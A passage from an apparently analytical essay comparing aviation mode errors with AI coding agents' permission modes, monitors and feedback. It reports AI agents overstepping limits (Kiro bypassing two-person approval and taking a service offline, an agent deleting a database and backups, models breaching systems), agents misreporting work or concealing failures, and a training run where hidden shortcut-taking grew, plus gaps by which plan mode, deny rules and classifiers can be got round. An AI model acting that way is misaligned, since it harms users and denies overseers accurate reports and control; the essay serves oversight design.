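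Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who think better explanations and fuller records of what agents do will solve the problem, but they point out that an explanation can be wrong, can increase trust that the agent hasn't earned, and helps only if someone reads it carefully. Better tools also don't help a person who has been approving requests all day. The Replit case is an example of a wrong explanation, since Lemkin's mistake about the rollback came from what the agent told him.

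The third objection is that AI systems won't need overseers once developers have aligned them, or made them reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They also doubt that training on human preferences can align AI systems, because people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical. That is a good reason not to treat approval as proof of good oversight. It applies less to methods that don't rely on human ratings, such as training on feedback from other AI systems, but Mitchell and colleagues see the spread of those methods as another reason to doubt that human feedback will keep correcting AI systems.

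## Which aviation lessons apply to AI agents

*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023) draws four lessons from aviation for designers of AI assistants. People are poor at watching for rare events, struggle to take over from a machine they haven't been following, lose skills they stop using, and trust automation too readily. All four would apply to a machine with only one mode. The three conditions for an automation surprise are more specific: action without an immediate command, gaps in the user's mental model, and weak feedback. Coding agents are a good place to test these conditions because some of their settings work much like modes.

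### One keystroke with two meanings

Suppose a coding agent has three settings. In "plan", it may read files and propose changes but not make them. In "ask first", it requests permission before each change. In "act freely", it makes changes without asking.

A developer can be wrong about the agent's active setting in two ways. If they expect it to act freely when it is set to ask first, they will come back from lunch to find it waiting for an answer. They lose an hour, but the mistake is obvious. When the agent is acting freely and the developer expects questions, the only immediate clue is that no question arrives. No question arrives while the agent is still reading files either, so the clue is about as useful as the empty window was to Palmer's captain.

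Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has six such settings, called permission modes. Pressing Shift+Tab usually moves to the next one, and a status bar shows the current mode. In the example below, a developer in a standard session wants to discuss a plan before any work starts.

| What the developer does | What the developer believes | What is the case | Status bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects plan mode and asks how to remove duplicate customer records | The agent can't edit files | Claude Code blocks edits | Plan mode on |
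| Waits while the agent reads the code | The agent can't edit files | Claude Code blocks edits | Plan mode on |
| Sees the finished plan and presses Shift+Tab to leave plan mode | The agent will wait for more instructions | The keystroke approves the plan | Plan mode label disappears |
| Rereads the plan, looking for problems | The agent is waiting | The agent is carrying out the plan | Plan mode label still absent |

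Just before the approval prompt opened, the same keys would only have changed the mode. With the prompt open, the developer has to press Escape before changing the mode. Pressing the keys without doing so is a mode error in the strict sense, and it closely resembles turning an altitude knob just after the autopilot has begun altitude capture.

### Enforced or only requested

According to Anthropic's documentation, the label "plan mode on" can also describe two different arrangements. Normally, Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan. In an interactive terminal session where a mode called "bypass permissions" is available, Claude Code still instructs the AI model to plan without editing, but any edit the model attempts goes through without a prompt. This can happen even when bypass mode isn't active, because one start-up option only adds it to the list of available modes.

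This exception may affect many people. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, according to Anthropic's August 2026 article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Under the rules Anthropic now documents, plan mode would have been only a request in any of those sessions that ran in a terminal. The share may have fallen since, because the article announced a new default. xAI's coding agent is stricter and rejects edits to anything except the plan file until the user approves.

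Limits that a user types into the conversation are weaker. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, checks actions before they run. If the user has written "don't push" (don't upload changes), the classifier treats that as a reason to block the upload. But Claude Code doesn't store the instruction as a rule, so it can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to make room for new material. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the software applies in every mode. Deny rules have gaps too, because one optional feature lets the agent issue commands in forms that the rules don't match.

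Lemkin's code freeze at Replit was also an instruction in a conversation. For an agent's user, mode awareness has to extend to knowing whether software enforces the setting or the model has merely been told to follow it.

### Do the three conditions hold?

Agents almost always meet the condition about uncommanded action, because an agent that works for an hour on one instruction may take hundreds of actions with no command immediately before them. The condition therefore can't explain why a surprise happens in one session and not in another. A change in the agent's authority that the user didn't order is a closer counterpart to an uncommanded mode change.

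Current AI agents make several mode changes on their own. xAI's agent can enter plan mode when a task looks ambiguous. In Claude Code, if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the software goes back to asking the user, much like a 737 changing mode when it reaches a speed limit. The changes in xAI's agent and Claude Code both reduce the agent's freedom, and the user soon finds out because a plan or a question appears. Claude Code's change back to auto mode is easier to miss, because it happens when the user approves the action the software asked about.

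A bigger change came with an update that made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans from 14 August 2026. A developer who relied on the old default could open a session expecting questions and get hardly any. In a terminal, Claude Code announces the change once, at the top of the first affected session. Developers who had chosen a default themselves kept it unless they agreed to switch.

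Gaps in users' mental models are easy to predict here, but harder to count. A complete model of auto mode would include the dozens of kinds of action that the classifier blocks, and the fact that entering auto mode suspends some of the user's own rules, such as one that allows any Python command. Users don't need to know all this, because by Bredereke and Lankenau's condition, a simple mental model is safe as long as the machine never does anything the model rules out. "Plan mode never changes my files" is a sensible simple model, but it fails in sessions where bypass mode is available. It would be better to make plan mode follow that rule in those sessions too than to teach users the exception.

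AI agents give weak feedback for a different reason than cockpit systems do. Pilots get a few letters on a display, while an agent's user can get a long stream of reasoning, commands and results. Mitchell and colleagues describe this material as dense, rapid, and spread across components that can change or disappear. Norman wanted feedback that a busy person would notice, and this stream may not meet that standard. Adding more text would probably make the feedback worse.

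The mode label is clearer than most cockpit labels because it uses ordinary words, but developers may not look at it. Pilots in the 747-400 experiment often didn't look at new labels, and Anthropic's tests did not measure whether developers knew which mode was active.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A pilot who knows that heading mode is active can predict the aircraft's heading for the next ten minutes, because an autopilot mode determines what the aircraft will do. An AI agent's permission mode determines only what the agent may do without asking, so a developer who knows that auto mode is active can rule out some actions, if the classifier works, but can predict little about which of the remaining actions the agent will take.

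The problem is what happens inside a mode, not the number of modes, since Claude Code has six and an airliner about 25. Rushby and colleagues could have a computer try every sequence of events because their simplified autopilot had a finite list of states. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, nobody can list an agent's possible action sequences in advance, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. But the permission system around the agent is ordinary software, so its designers could check much of it with Rushby's method. Checking the rule "plan mode never edits" should quickly reveal the bypass exception.

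Pilots and users of AI agents also differ in training. Wang and colleagues note that earlier research on supervising automation studied trained operators of machines with fixed functions, whereas agents' users are often ordinary people delegating open-ended tasks in plain language. Pilots also need a rating for each type of aircraft, while a developer can switch between two agents in an afternoon. One press of the mode keys switches xAI's agent from its normal setting to planning, but switches Claude Code from Manual, the mode that asks first, to one that accepts file edits without asking. Most of the pilots Sarter and Woods studied misunderstood their autothrottle despite their training, so this difference may matter less than it seems. But it does mean that the makers of agents can't rely on training to protect users from a misleading design.

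AI agents can also do damage faster than aircraft automation. The Strasbourg crew had 58 seconds to notice their descent, and the Amsterdam crew had more than a minute and a half between the mode change and the stall. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database and its backups in about nine seconds. Pilots usually have some time to recover an aircraft on the wrong path, while some deletions are final at once. Cockpit displays are mostly designed to help pilots notice a problem sooner, which helps little if the damage is done before anyone could read the display.

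Experience teaches pilots only part of what they need to know about their automation, but their knowledge of the 737 stays valid for years. What an agent's user learns can go out of date without warning, because the AI model and the software around it may change between sessions. Anthropic's page on permission modes links particular behaviours to more than a dozen different version numbers. The company can also switch auto mode off from its own servers, and then a session set to start in auto mode starts in Manual instead.

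International rules require governments to investigate airline accidents, whereas AI companies have more say over what the public learns. In late July 2026, the security testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular considered the breaches a single issue, but the four companies disclosed them separately, with Google last. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's model had broken into three companies.

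Public incident databases give only a partial record of incidents involving AI agents. When Wang and colleagues compared 20 incidents from one database with 16 from another, all with "agent" in the title, only six appeared in both. Reports also seldom record an agent's approval settings consistently, so even a collection of 695 incidents can't show how often someone was wrong about which setting was active.

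### A reading and a written account

The most serious difference between cockpits and AI agents is the source of the feedback. An annunciator label comes from the flight system's record of its own mode, and that record also controls what the system does next. The crews at San Francisco and Amsterdam misunderstood HOLD and RETARD, but both labels were correct. The light on some mode buttons shows the pilot's request instead of the system's state, but an engineer can fix that by connecting the light to the mode.

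A coding agent's status bar can work like a cockpit annunciator, because ordinary software can set it directly from the permission mode. But when the agent reports that it has finished the job and the tests pass, the AI model generates that report in the same way as the rest of its text. The model usually has a record of its commands to draw on, and the report is often correct, but nothing guarantees that it matches the record.

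An agent's report can be wrong because the agent was working from a false premise. For example, Davidov's agent reported that it had treated a folder of photographs as empty. Similarly, the autothrottle at Amsterdam used a false height. Reading the system's state more faithfully would not have corrected either error. But an agent can also misdescribe what it did or what led it to do so, and this problem has no close equivalent in an annunciator.

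Google has measured how training can widen that second gap. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Open mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

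Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If the number of shortcuts rose at the same rate, there were about 126 at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46 (126 × 0.364), roughly four times as many. Anyone who judged the run by counting mentions would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

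Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The result is limited because the penalized run was small and not part of any production model. It also does not show that the model was deliberately hiding anything. The numbers can be explained by training having made certain words less likely to appear.

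Written reasoning still had some value as a warning. At the end of the run, nearly two thirds of the model's shortcuts appeared in its reasoning. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Users have no practical way to know whether another developer follows the same policy, so they can't tell how strongly the absence of any mention of shortcuts suggests that an agent took none.

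Google's finding doesn't cover the reports that agents write for their users, which are separate from this reasoning. But developers do train models on the quality of their answers. If graders prefer reports of clean success, training could make agents admit failure less often in the reports that users rely on. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures.

Feedback is safer when it comes from something other than the agent's account. Before a command that would discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code runs its own check for such changes and passes the result to the classifier. It also generally withholds the contents of files and web pages from the classifier, so that hostile text in them can't directly influence the decision. A user can get similar feedback from a list of changed files that software compiles by comparing the files themselves.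 The list's accuracy doesn't depend on the agent, though it won't explain why the agent made the changes.

### Proposals for better feedback

Several changes that researchers and designers propose for agents already exist in some form in Claude Code, but Anthropic has reported a large user test of only one.

| Proposal | Form in Claude Code | Anthropic's test with users |
|---|---|---|
| Show the pending action | A prompt containing the command | Testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands |
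| Show current permissions | A mode label in the status bar | None reported |
| Signal a change in authority | A one-time notice of the new default | None reported |
| Keep logs outside the model | A list of recently blocked actions, and session histories that the classifier stops the agent from altering | None reported |
| Pause before an irreversible step | A prompt before deleting important folders | No separate test reported |

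To test permission prompts, a research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. Only 143 testers refused. The study resembles the test with planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues proposed.

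The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing at random. The early rate was already poor, so pausing less often would not solve the problem by itself.

Claude Code pauses before deleting important folders. In auto mode in a terminal, it refuses the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes, which sensibly avoids treating silence as consent. But the check detects only particular deletion commands, and other commands can remove the same folders.

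A display of permissions would also have to show which systems the agent can reach, as well as its mode. Wang and colleagues describe an Amazon agent, Kiro, that was supposed to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated access, got past a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A label reading "ask first" or "act freely" would not have revealed the inherited access.

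An agent's logs, like flight recorders, are mainly useful after an incident. They could provide evidence that incident databases lack, including which permission mode was active and when it changed. Cockpit trials suggest that a more noticeable signal of a change in authority would help users notice the change but not understand what it meant.

Human review may work better on an agent's plans than on its individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. The comparison is loose, because developers can reject a plan for being clumsy or dangerous, and an agent may not follow the plan it presented. Still, the figures suggest that people engage more when they can see what the work is for.

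### Can people keep up?

A sceptic could object that nobody can follow a fast agent, however good the display, so we should rely mainly on hard limits and automated monitors. This idea is older than AI agents. Sellen and Horvitz recall that when autopilots were new, some specialists asked whether computers should monitor pilots instead of the other way round.

The prompt test supports the sceptic. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

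Monitors did less well against attacks designed to beat them. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and the classifier missed 12% of the attacks. After Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate fell to 7%.

The prompt test may overstate the gap. Anthropic published the results to justify a new default in its own product. The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own data at risk. And a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without a false alarm rate, which Anthropic doesn't give for this experiment. At one customer, Gusto, the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions, but we don't know how many of those blocks were mistakes.

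Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users may choose different modes for different work, and an AI model did the grading.

The test also covered only one kind of display, a prompt showing the text of a command. People might do much better with a prompt that stated the consequence, such as the deletion of 15,000 photographs. The claim that no display could help goes well beyond the evidence, at least when the agent waits for an answer before acting.

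Aviation partly supports the case for automatic protection. Comparing two sensors protects an aircraft without any help from its pilots, but MCAS was also automatic, and it contributed to two fatal crashes. A classifier that checks an AI agent's actions can also fail, and its pauses and refusals add modes that the user has to understand.

Hard limits work best for actions that someone can name in advance, such as deleting backups, and they work however tired the user is. A monitor can cover many dangerous actions that nobody thought to forbid, but it will be less reliable at catching harmless actions that the user didn't want. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment suggests that they should review these changes separately, with time to consider the consequences, because a reviewer who sees such a change among dozens of routine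 prompts will probably approve it.
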